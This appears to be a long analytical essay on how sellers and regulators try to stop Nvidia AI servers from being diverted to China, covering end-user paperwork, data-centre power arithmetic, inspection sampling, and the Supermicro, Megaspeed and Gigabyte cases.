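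Nvidia told CRN that the case shows its due diligence "works well", and that the accused never received its chips. That is fair, but in April 2024 English came back to the same seller asking for 500 H100 chips for a different Thai company, with a new certificate naming that company as the end user. If the seller screened only the new buyer, it would have missed the earlier order, because the link between the two orders was English himself. Sellers should record failed orders under the names of both the buyer and the person who brought the order.

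The signed certifications didn't expose the scheme. In early 2024 BIS received an anonymous email with screenshots of the correspondence, and in February 2026 border officers at Newark airport took the phone of Matthew Kelly, another of the accused. It held messages in which Zheng told the others not to mention China. In one message English said he wanted it in writing that nothing illegal was going on, an assurance similar to the one the seller had wanted from him. US prosecutors unsealed charges against all three men in March 2026, accusing them of conspiring to commit smuggling and export control violations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

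### Does the order fit the building?

A seller that doubts the buyer's word can ask the data centre's operator. BIS recommends getting a written attestation that the end user has permission to operate there and that the site has the infrastructure for the servers. This takes a few emails, a phone call and some days of waiting, or a flight and a day's work if the seller sends someone to look. The attestation is better evidence than the buyer's statement because it comes from another company, but that company may want the buyer's rent, and it can only confirm what the buyer has arranged so far.

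The seller can also test the claim with arithmetic. An eight-chip server of the H100 or H200 generation draws about 10 kW when it is working hard, so an order for 1,000 of them needs:

1,000 × 10 kW = 10,000 kW = 10 MW

The ordered hardware would use roughly as much electricity as 8,000 average American homes. Cooling and electrical losses might add another 20% to 50%. If the named site is an office building with a server room, the order doesn't match the site, regardless of what the buyer has signed.

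| Order or cluster | Eight-chip servers | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|
| The Lisbon company | 40 | 0.4 MW |
| The Thai purchase order | 232 | 2.3 MW |
| The chips DeepSeek reported for its V3 model | 256 | 2.6 MW |
| Servers that Aperia allegedly resold | 917 | 9.2 MW |
| The worked example | 1,000 | 10 MW |
| The chips Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model | 2,000 | 20 MW |

The Aperia row assumes that all 917 servers were eight-chip machines. Prices suggest this is about right. If the $250 million that prosecutors attributed to Wei and his colleague covers the same servers, each cost about $270,000, close to the $266,330 per server in the Thai order.

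A seller can start checking a site's power with questions it needs to ask for delivery anyway: how many kilowatts each rack gets, how the room is cooled, and how much weight the floor will bear. A buyer with a real installation has an engineer who can answer these quickly. The buyer's contract with the data centre normally states how much power it has reserved, and the seller can ask to see that page. Operators often advertise a site's total capacity, and planning applications and aerial photographs can show whether the building has the substation and cooling equipment to support it.

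A 20 MW data centre may have no spare capacity, though, because it may have let all of it to other customers. Cooling and wiring matter too, because many older data centres supply less than 10 kW to a whole rack, which isn't enough for even one of these servers at full load.

The test works best on large orders. Few sites in Portugal could house 1,000 servers, and the server maker could phone the likely ones in a morning. Almost any commercial data centre could supply 0.4 MW for the 40 servers in the actual order, so the Lisbon company would pass easily by naming one.

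BIS also advises sellers to find out whether a data centre has enough power to run more than 10 MW of servers with advanced chips, and to look harder at sites that do, because they may give Chinese companies access to enough chips to train AI models. The threshold applies to the whole site, so even an order of 40 servers for a 100 MW data centre deserves the extra scrutiny.

BIS's power threshold for extra scrutiny is a rather loose test for training. DeepSeek's V3 cluster would have needed only about a quarter of that power, and the 32 racks in Jakarta, at roughly 120 kW each, need a little under 4 MW. Either could be housed in a building below the threshold, and running a finished model takes much less power.

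About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026 waiting to go to mainland China, according to Mills. They would need 750 MW in eight-chip servers, not counting cooling. Most of the licensed chips have to stay in Hong Kong, which can't power them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. A seller offered a very large order for installation there should ask for proof of the power supply. If the buyer has none, the seller should question where the servers will really run.

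Honest buyers can also fail the power test. Servers and buildings both take a long time to get ready, so companies order servers months before their buildings are finished, and a site may have no power on the day the seller checks. The seller can ask for the grid connection agreement and hold the delivery until the power is on, but the buyer may not wait if a competitor will ship immediately.

### Which false buyers get through

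Paper checks are good at finding a buyer that lacks something a genuine one would have, such as a trading history, an office, a data centre or a consistent story. The Thai order failed in this way. A careless front company with a virtual office and a freight forwarder's address should fail too, if someone reads the file. These checks cost little compared with a $14 million order, and a seller that skips them could end up supplying buyers who made little effort to deceive it.

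But a patient diverter can buy most of what is missing by taking over an old company with clean owners, putting up a decent website and renting a few racks, all for a small fraction of what the servers cost. It can also use a real company. Aperia had a chief financial officer, a head of sales and a cloud subsidiary. If the charges are true, its promise to keep the servers was false, but almost everything a supplier could have looked up about it was accurate.

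The seller's own staff can also defeat the checks, as they did at Cadence. A separate compliance team sees the customer name that sales staff entered. It needs to talk to the people who met the customer, but they may earn a commission on the sale.

Court cases can show how a check failed, but nobody knows how many false buyers pass the checks. Anonymous tips set off both the Singapore and the Thai investigations, and schemes that nobody reported don't appear in court records.

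Some buyers decide to resell only after the sale, so every document in the server maker's file can be accurate when it ships. Suppose the Lisbon company rents space near Porto for two months, and the data centre there truthfully confirms that it has the power and is expecting 40 servers. The register correctly lists the company's owners as Portuguese. The company installs the servers when they arrive, but six weeks later it accepts an offer for them from a dealer in Shenzhen.

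## Inspecting servers after delivery

The server maker can't tell from its file on the Lisbon company that the 40 servers have left Porto. Someone has to go and look, unless the chips can report where they are. Inspectors may still be deceived, even though they only have to walk through a data centre with a list of serial numbers. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, a Californian server maker, over a scheme that allegedly hid the loss of billions of dollars' worth of servers from inspectors.

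### Who can walk in

A seller has no right to inspect servers after the sale unless the sales contract grants it. A useful clause gives the address where the machines will run, lets the seller or its agent in at short notice, and allows the seller to hold later deliveries if the buyer refuses. The clause binds only the buyer. The Lisbon company would still need permission from its landlord, the data centre near Porto, to bring visitors, and the clause wouldn't bind the dealer in Shenzhen. A seller that leases out its servers is in a stronger position because it still owns them.

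In practice, the seller's strongest leverage is the buyer's next order. A buyer waiting for another 200 servers has a reason to allow an inspection, but one that already has all the machines it wants can refuse and leave the dispute to lawyers.

US officials don't need a contract clause to inspect servers after delivery. Such a visit is called a post-shipment verification, a kind of end-use check in which officials confirm that exported goods are at the location and with the recipient that the exporter declared. But officials have no power to force their way into a building in Portugal or Thailand, so they depend on the company's cooperation and usually on the host government's consent. BIS can put a company it couldn't check on its Unverified List, which makes American suppliers wary of the company and adds paperwork to their sales to it.

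The seller's staff, a hired auditor or a government official can inspect the servers. The seller's engineers know the product best, and someone who has built a hundred of these servers has a fair chance of noticing a fake. But the sales team may arrange the visit, and a bad report costs colleagues their commission. A hired auditor earns no commission on the sale, but it has an interest in being hired again. Its staff are used to checking labels against lists and may never have seen the inside of an AI server. Neither the buyer nor the seller chooses the government official, and lying to one is a federal crime. But there are few of these officials, and they tend to come by appointment because they need consent.

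### What the inspector checks

The seller's shipping records list the serial number of each server and, if the factory recorded them, those of the chips inside. The inspector picks servers from this list, asks to see them and compares the label on each one with the records. A matching label does not prove that the server or its chips are the ones the seller shipped.

To learn more, the inspector needs the server switched on. Most servers contain a small second computer, the baseboard management controller, which keeps its own copy of the serial number and a log of faults and restarts. Nvidia's software can also list the chips' serial numbers. The chips sit under heavy heat sinks, so the software is the only practical way to read those numbers without taking the server apart. If the label, the controller and all eight chips match the factory's records, the server is very probably the one that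 shipped.

A server may still be there only for the visit. Evidence of regular use is harder to produce overnight, because it builds up over months in the logs, the network traffic and above all the electricity bill. If the Lisbon company's 40 servers worked hard for a whole month, they would use:

40 × 10 kW × 720 hours = 288,000 kWh

Even an honest owner's electricity bill will be below the full-load figure, since few servers are busy all the time. But if the meter for the company's 40 servers shows 5,000 kWh a month, less than one busy server would use, the inspector should ask why the total is so low. None of these tests identifies who is logged in to the servers.

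### How many machines to check

An inspector can check 40 servers one by one, but has to check a sample when a buyer has 10,000 servers in several buildings.

Suppose 5% of the servers are missing. A server picked at random is present with probability 0.95, so the chance that every server in a sample is present is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each pick. The inspector wants a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, so the chance of finding none has to fall to 5% or less:

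0.95^58 = 0.051

0.95^59 = 0.048

If 5% of the servers are missing, an inspector who checks 59 randomly chosen servers has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1% are missing, the inspector needs to check 299, because the chance of finding none missing is then 0.99^299, or just under 0.05. Dividing 3 by the missing share gives the approximate sample size. At ten minutes a server, one person can check 59 in about ten hours and 299 in about fifty.

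If 5% of servers are missing, a random sample of 59 gives the inspector a 95% chance of detecting it, whether the fleet has 5,000 servers or 100,000. The sample can be somewhat smaller for the same share missing if the fleet isn't much larger than the sample. If 10 servers are missing out of 1,000, the inspector has to check 258 for the same chance of detection. If only one is missing, the inspector has to check 950. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch bulk diversion but a poor way to catch a buyer who diverts a single server, which matters because one eight-chip server can run Kimi K2 Thinking.

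The arithmetic holds only if the inspector chooses the machines at random. If the host leads the inspector to the nearest row of racks, the results apply only to that row. The inspector should also draw the serial numbers on arrival, because a dishonest host who gets the list a week ahead has time to prepare.

The inspector also needs access to every room. Suppose 20 of the 59 servers are in a locked area said to belong to another tenant. Even if the missing servers are spread evenly, checking the other 39 gives only an 86% chance of finding a gap. They probably aren't spread evenly, because someone hiding a gap would claim that the missing servers were in the locked area. The safe rule is to count any unseen server as missing until someone shows otherwise.

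Finally, each label has to belong to the machine it is on. If 5% of the servers are missing, each has been replaced by a replica with a matching label, and the inspector spots one replica in ten, then each check has only a 0.5% chance of revealing a missing server. The inspector would have to check 598 machines instead of 59 to have the same chance of finding at least one. If the inspector can't spot replicas at all, even checking every machine in the building won't reveal that servers are missing.

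### The Supermicro indictment

Prosecutors in the case against the three people linked to Supermicro allege that all three assumptions failed. They accuse Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company in 1993 and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor whom they call a "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty. Liaw denies the charges, and no court has yet tried the case.

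According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, order servers from Supermicro as if for the company's own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers this way between 2024 and 2025. About $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

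At the price in the Thai order, $2.5 billion would buy about 9,400 eight-chip servers, which would need 94 MW before cooling. Newer servers cost more, so the real number was probably lower, but running them would still have taken tens of megawatts. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, prosecutors allege that Chang helped produce false lease agreements to suggest that Company-1 had enough data centre space. Calling the landlords might have shown whether the leases were real.

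Supermicro's compliance team had doubts about Company-1 and acted on them several times. By the quarter that ended in June 2024, Company-1 was Supermicro's eleventh most profitable customer and brought in $99.7 million of revenue, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) reports that the jump in sales led the team to audit the customer and pause shipments that October. The team paused them again in April 2025 but quickly lifted the hold, and the $510 million worth of servers left for China in the following weeks.

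The indictment alleges that the defendants drafted false answers to the team's questions and "pressured certain of the U.S. Manufacturer's compliance team members" to authorise shipments. Liaw was a senior vice-president and a director, so the people he allegedly pressured were saying no to someone near the top of the company.

In August 2025 the compliance team ordered another review. Its auditors visited a warehouse that Company-1 had rented and saw what looked like Supermicro servers. Prosecutors say that these were non-working replicas from a stock of thousands, and that the real machines were already in China. Chang had allegedly managed the auditors' access and arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and Company-1 paid for one auditor's entertainment during the visit. Within days BIS asked Supermicro to hold all shipments to Company-1, and the request was still in force when prosecutors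 filed the indictment seven months later.

The Commerce Department then made its own visit in December 2025. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker putting labels and serial number stickers on replicas to prepare for it. According to the indictment, as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), Sun also made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection. Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, later wrote that the scheme had deceived federal authorities as well as the company, but the Justice Department describes the use of replicas only as an attempt to pass the inspection. BIS had asked for the hold four months earlier, so its officers presumably already had doubts when they arrived.

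| Alleged deception | Check it targeted |
|---|---|
| False records naming Company-1 as the end user | The buyer's declaration of end use |
| False leases | The comparison of the order with the buildings |
| Pressure on compliance staff | The seller's power to hold shipments |
| A "friendly" auditor and managed access | The auditor's independence and free choice of machines |
| Replicas of servers | The count of machines on site |
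| Serial number labels on the replicas | The comparison with shipping records |

A small sample would have been enough. Even if only half of Company-1's servers had left, auditors who tried to switch on and identify five chosen at random would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one missing. But they would have needed electricity and a way to log in, and servers boxed in a warehouse have neither.

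The boxes themselves were suspicious. AI servers lose value quickly, so a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them wants to start using them. A building that isn't ready can explain a few months in storage, but it is a weaker explanation when the customer keeps ordering more servers.

Bloomberg's sources identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company involved in Thailand's national AI effort. They said Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, was one of several final customers. The indictment names neither company, and US authorities haven't publicly accused either of wrongdoing. Alibaba denies any involvement and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Bloomberg couldn't reach OBON.

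### What the company found when it looked

Supermicro had already investigated itself once while the scheme was allegedly running. In late 2024, after its auditor Ernst & Young resigned, a board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). If 5% of transactions had been bad, a random sample of 11 would have had about a 43% chance of including a bad one. Even then, the reviewer might have seen nothing wrong, since the alleged scheme depended on false paperwork.

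After the arrests, Supermicro cut ties with all three men and made its head of trade compliance, DeAnna Luna, acting chief compliance officer. At the time of the 2024 inquiry the chief financial officer had also held the compliance post, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024*. The company also advertised several import and export compliance jobs, the National Law Review notes. Liang called Supermicro a victim of the scheme. (The company has a criminal conviction of its own, from 2006, over exports to Iran.)

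Two independent directors then ran a second inquiry, with outside lawyers and forensic accountants. Supermicro (2026) announced on 20 August that the investigators had found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme, or that the company "directly sold export-controlled products to known restricted parties or locations". They also concluded that its compliance staff had acted in good faith.

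These findings are narrower than they sound. Liaw had left by then, so he wasn't a current member of senior management. Supermicro sold to Company-1, so it may never have sold directly to a known restricted party, even if every allegation is true. Because of the inquiry, Supermicro also disciplined staff in sales, technical support and business development, and dismissed some of them, for breaking company policy or its code of conduct. In May Liang had told investors that nobody at the company was involved except those named in the indictment. The company hasn't said what the disciplined employees did, so their violations don't show that they joined the alleged conspiracy.

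Supermicro's board adopted all the investigators' recommendations for improving export compliance. The announcement didn't list them, so an outsider can't tell whether the company now inspects its customers' servers differently.

### Where the cases stand

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 to four counts under a deal with prosecutors. Three match the conspiracies in the March indictment: to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. The fourth is conspiracy to obstruct justice. The court will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

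His plea makes it much harder to argue that no scheme existed, but it doesn't establish that Liaw directed one. The judge moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro and argued that the company's documents could help the defence. Constantin reports that Chang hasn't appeared in court, although Bloomberg wrote in May that he had pleaded not guilty.

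Prosecutors haven't charged Supermicro. The grand jury's subpoena covers the company's compliance programme and internal controls as well as the three men, and Supermicro has also received subpoenas or inquiries from the Securities and Exchange Commission, BIS and foreign authorities. In the summer of 2026, Taiwanese investigators detained four Supermicro employees for questioning about a suspected diversion of AI servers. The company denied that investigators had raided its Taiwan office and said it was cooperating, according to Focus Taiwan's *Supermicro says Taiwan office not raided, cooperating with export probe* (2026).

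### What would have been harder to fake

An unannounced visit would have left no time to set out replicas. The International Atomic Energy Agency already makes unannounced visits to uranium enrichment plants, under agreements that governments accepted in advance. A server maker could ask for similar terms in its sales contract, but data centres have good security reasons for wanting to know who is coming, and a buyer can go to a competitor that doesn't ask. As a workable compromise, the inspector could name the week in advance but choose the building and the serial numbers on the day.

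The most useful change would be to inspect servers while they are powered on. To pass, a replica would have to start up, list eight chips with the right serial numbers and finish a known calculation in the expected time. That would take real chips, which are what the diverter wants to sell. Someone could in principle alter the software to report false numbers, but newer chips can sign a report about themselves with a secret key from the factory, which is much harder to imitate than a sticker.

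The check works only on installed machines, so the contract should set a date by which the buyer must have the servers running. Until then, the seller should treat servers still in their boxes as unverified. An honest buyer whose building isn't ready in time would need an extension and a second visit.

The third change is to let someone other than the seller choose the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had hired and paid their own environmental auditors. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their emissions. For AI servers, the chip designer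 or BIS could assign the auditor and get the report at the same time as the seller. Repeat checks by a second team matter too, since an assigned auditor can still accept hospitality.

Some checks on AI hardware already exist. Nvidia has reportedly sent field inspectors to its customers in Asia, and independent laboratories must test H200s before they leave the United States for China. But the public accounts of the Supermicro audits don't mention anyone switching a server on, and no seller has published results from unannounced visits or from auditors assigned by someone other than the seller.

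Better inspections would still find diversion only after it had happened. The $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China within about three weeks in the spring of 2025, and the auditors saw the replicas in August. If an inspector goes to Porto three months after delivery, asks to see all 40 servers and finds empty racks, the server maker can stop selling to the Lisbon company and report the loss to BIS. It will know the serial numbers of the missing machines, but the inspection won't show who has them.

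## Tracing machines across several sellers

Suppose the Lisbon company had spread its buying. It orders 40 eight-chip servers from each of three server makers and tells all three that the servers will go to the same data centre near Porto, where it has 0.5 MW reserved. Each maker calculates that its 40 servers need about 0.4 MW, which fits, and ships them. Together the orders need about 1.2 MW, so the data centre can run only 50 of the 120 servers. The makers weren't careless, but none could tell from its own order that the other 70 would lack power there.

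### One customer, several sets of records

Split orders also hide how much computing power a customer is gathering. Many ordinary businesses might buy 40 servers, so an order of that size wouldn't look unusual to any one maker. But if seven makers each sold the Lisbon company 40, it would have 2,240 chips, more than DeepSeek reported using for its V3 model.

Nvidia, the chip designer, deals with all of the makers, but its records mostly don't show where chips go after they reach the makers' factories. To count one customer's chips, Nvidia has to ask every maker for its sales to that customer and add up the figures.

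A customer's total across sellers can be wrong even if every seller reports honestly. A maker that sold through a distributor may have only the distributor's name. If the maker and the distributor both report the sale, the same server counts twice unless someone compares serial numbers. The customer may also buy under several names. When BIS put the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and six other firms on the Entity List in November 2026, the entries included two Malaysian companies, MSFusion and Speedmatrix, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The entries also gave "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed's Singapore and Thai companies. Searching a sales database for "Megaspeed" would miss sales under any of these names.

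A refusal to sell runs into the same difficulty. When Nvidia puts a company on its "no sell" list, its own sales staff stop dealing with that company. But server makers are separate businesses, and they may have large stocks of chips that Nvidia sold them months ago. The refusal stops them from selling to that company only if Nvidia tells them about it, they choose to comply (or fear losing their supply of chips), and they recognise the customer under whatever name it uses. The Entity List, by contrast, is law and binds every company that handles US-controlled goods, whether or not Nvidia has contacted it.

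Nvidia can instruct its partners to restrict sales. After BIS tightened its rules in November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (Liew, 2026, *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI server shipments to Malaysia*). Partners can easily follow that instruction because every shipment lists a destination. An instruction to stop supplying one customer is harder to follow, because the customer can buy from a dealer instead.

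### Megaspeed, from suspicion to blacklist

Megaspeed bought large quantities of Nvidia hardware for data centres in South-East Asia. In a joint statement of 16 November 2026, the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) wrote that Commerce had begun investigating the company in 2024, after its monitoring for diverted semiconductors found suspicious activity. In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.

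In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents, working with Singaporean officers, did an end-use check at the company and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time. (She is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.) The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The joint statement includes no findings from the check.

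Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee Nvidia's reason for the cut-off on 3 December 2026. He told Senator Mike Rounds that Nvidia had been inspecting Megaspeed's data centres and had got the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Some of the equipment was still packaged, awaiting installation. Because the Supermicro case allegedly involved a stock of replica servers, an inspector who can't open a box should count its contents as missing.

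Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, decided to stop selling to Megaspeed, and Huang said he heard of it only afterwards, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Huang couldn't tell the senators whether Nvidia had passed its concerns on to the Commerce Department at the time, and promised to find out. Export rules generally don't require a seller to report a customer it has turned away, whereas American banks must report suspicious transactions. A buyer that one seller refuses can therefore go to the next, which starts with no record of the buyer.

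That may be what happened here. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found Malaysian trade records of Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after the cut-off. That is more than seven times the size of the Jakarta order.

The imported chips are unlikely to have been old stock from before the cut-off, because the first GB300 systems reached customers only in July 2025. They also don't look like repairs. An Nvidia spokesman said that Commerce had since let the company send Megaspeed parts and replacements, but the imports cost $787 million for 17,544 chips, or about $45,000 each, close to what Indosat paid per chip for complete racks. If the trade records are right, somebody supplied Megaspeed with new machines after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. It isn't publicly known who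 that was, or whether they had heard about the ban. A supplier that hadn't might have been reassured by Nvidia's own partner programme, in which Megaspeed was still an official Cloud Partner in November 2026.

#### The 50,000 missing from the count

Nvidia had given US officials a count of the chips that Megaspeed bought through its hardware partners. Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 chips too low. At the Jakarta price, that many chips would cost more than $2 billion, though some were probably older and cheaper.

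An undercount like this undermines inspections as well as paperwork. An inspector works from a list and looks for each machine on it. Suppose a customer has bought 150 servers but only 100 are on the list. The inspector finds all 100 and correctly reports that every listed server is present, while the other 50 could be anywhere. Random sampling doesn't help, because a sample drawn from an incomplete list will never include a server that isn't on it.

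Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its inventory checks at Megaspeed had found everything where it should be. If those checks relied on the same count, they did not cover the other 50,000 chips. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips were in them.

Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment. The two operators may have known the owner by another name, the machines may have come and gone, or Nvidia's list of visits may have been wrong. Written confirmation from each operator, with serial numbers and the date, would have ruled out most of these explanations.

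Nvidia's account of cutting off Megaspeed has also changed. In November 2025 it said it had asked the US government whether it needed to drop the company and had been told no. In about August 2026, according to a person familiar with the call, Teter told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity around Alice Huang. By December, Nvidia's reason was that Megaspeed wouldn't open its boxes. These accounts could all be true. But a server maker would probably ignore a customer's bad press, and would find it much harder to ignore a refusal to open boxes.

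#### A listing based on risk

BIS filed the rule adding Megaspeed and the six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Applications for a licence to supply them now face a presumption of refusal. BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies are, or will become, involved in diverting advanced chips. It did not find that any diversion had occurred, because a listing requires only reasonable cause to believe that such a risk exists, which is far less than a prosecutor must prove. The sources that Bot Mutiny reviewed report no criminal charges against Megaspeed.

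One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal means to protect its rights.

In the seventeen months between Nvidia's refusal and the listing, a server maker that had seen no red flag could lawfully deliver to Megaspeed in Malaysia, provided the buyer's ultimate parent wasn't Chinese. Agencies sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a company they are investigating, and that may have happened here. During such a delay, honest sellers keep supplying the suspect. Even now the listing covers only the companies it names, because BIS has suspended the affiliates rule until January 2027. A seller would still need a licence under the November rule to supply a new subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore, but might not need one to supply a new subsidiary in Lisbon.

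Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left in August 2025. According to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), the company says it cooperated with the inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance. Wong (2026) reports in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* that Singapore's own inquiry continues and that its investigators are checking end users and documents.

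The census could be useful, because the buyer is the one party that should have a complete record of its purchases from every seller. But counting the chips now in Megaspeed's racks would show only what it still has. To work out what is gone, the lawyers would need every supplier's shipping list, by serial number, sent directly to them so that Megaspeed couldn't edit it. Megaspeed is also paying for the work, the same arrangement that went badly with the factory auditors in Gujarat. And the machines may be moved during the count, since Megaspeed's largest landlord has dropped it as a tenant.

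At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying when he said there was no evidence of diversion. He answered that he had believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. He may well have believed that, but if Nvidia's count of a customer's purchases left out 50,000 chips, its failure to find evidence was weak support for the belief.

### A rack in Shanghai with a Malaysian serial number

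The Gigabyte case is smaller, and the evidence is more exact. On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a system with 72 Blackwell chips, made by the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte, had been installed in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. The reporters identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. At a press conference the following Monday, Gigabyte said it had traced the numbers to a shipment it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Gigabyte said the equipment should not have ended up in Shanghai and that the company didn't know how it got there.

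A server maker traced a serial number to a customer in one weekend. The records existed and worked, but for about a year nobody had a reason to look the number up.

The Malaysian customer had given Gigabyte the written assurances it requires from customers that they won't divert its servers. Gigabyte also tells customers that they may not rent computing power to Chinese-backed companies. It hasn't named the Malaysian customer, and it declined to say whether Megaspeed is a customer. According to shipping records that Reuters had examined earlier, Gigabyte's server business was one of the companies that supplied Nvidia hardware to Megaspeed's subsidiary in Indonesia from 2024 to 2026. The timing of Megaspeed's large GB300 imports into Malaysia that November suggests that it could be the customer, but Gigabyte has other Malaysian customers and nobody has published a document that links this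 rack to Megaspeed.

Gigabyte kept selling to the customer in small quantities after the shipment that included the rack. It says it will stop immediately if it finds that the customer broke their agreement. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* points out that serial numbers often help a seller discover a breach only after it has happened. But Gigabyte now has a clear warning sign, and it would be unwise to send that customer anything more, including spare parts, before it gets an explanation.

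*Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026), an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, gives a more guarded account of the same press conference, in which Gigabyte was still investigating whether the rack in China was the one it had shipped. The two accounts are compatible, because Gigabyte matched numbers on paper to numbers in its files, which doesn't prove that the rack is the same one. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege, people put genuine serial numbers on fake machines.

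The numbers seem to have come to light because of a loan. Chinese documents indicate that the rack was collateral for about $14 million of borrowing, according to Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026). At Megaspeed's import price, a 72-chip rack is worth about $3.2 million, so the lender may have had other security, the rack may sell for much more in Shanghai, or its valuation may have been inflated. This was probably not the only such rack. Reuters found Chinese central bank records of up to $270 million worth of AI computing equipment that companies linked to Alice Huang had used to raise money, much of it listed at the same data centre.

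Lenders care about serial numbers because they want to be sure that a particular machine exists and that the borrower hasn't pledged it to someone else. Sellers should care for the same reason. The lender's paperwork in Shanghai recorded where the rack was, but the seller's paperwork still listed it in Malaysia. A journalist was the first to compare the two.

### What customs officers can add

Bloomberg learned of Megaspeed's GB300s from import records. Unlike a seller's files, these records cover a company's imports from every supplier, so an official can add up the Malaysian import declarations under one company's name to get its total across all server makers.

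However, the totals are only as reliable as the declarations. An importer can use several companies, describe a server as ordinary computer equipment or understate its value. Import records also do not show whether goods later left the country, as the servers in the Supermicro case allegedly did.

Seizures have so far supplied only small amounts of physical evidence. In October 2026 Malaysian authorities seized 30 servers. If they were eight-chip machines at the price in the Thai order, they were worth about $8 million, or roughly a hundredth of what Megaspeed imported in one month. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* covers both countries' inquiries and mentions charges against a Chinese national over 917 servers. Those appear to be Singapore's charges against Shi Bingzhe over the machines that Aperia allegedly resold, not a new Malaysian case.

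Each seized server has a serial number that leads to its maker, its first buyer and a signed end-user statement. Thirty servers from one consignment might lead back to three makers and a single dealer. If each maker investigates only its own machines, none of them will notice that all thirty went through the same dealer.

### How many chips reach China

Nobody has counted the restricted chips in China, and published estimates have very wide ranges. The best known is from a June 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide because they relied largely on press reports of smuggling deals and had to make assumptions about how much those reports missed.

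The Financial Times gave a narrower figure in July 2025, reporting that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had reached China in the previous three months. Its reporters relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. At the Jakarta price, $1 billion buys about 23,000 chips.

Later court cases make the lowest estimates hard to believe, at least for 2025. The $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China through Company-1 in about three weeks that spring would have contained about 12,000 to 15,000 chips, depending on the price. If all $2.5 billion worth of servers that Company-1 bought went to China, they would have contained around 60,000 to 75,000 chips. The Departments of Commerce and Justice count seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars.

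Adding these figures together would be a mistake. Company-1's three weeks fall inside, or very close to, the three months the Financial Times examined, so both totals may include some of the same servers. Megaspeed's 50,000 chips don't belong in the sum because they are missing from a count and may be in Malaysia. A tally of seized or traced serial numbers would avoid double counting, but nobody publishes one.

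My only inference beyond the sources is that tens of thousands of chips a year is close to the minimum and the low hundreds of thousands is plausible.

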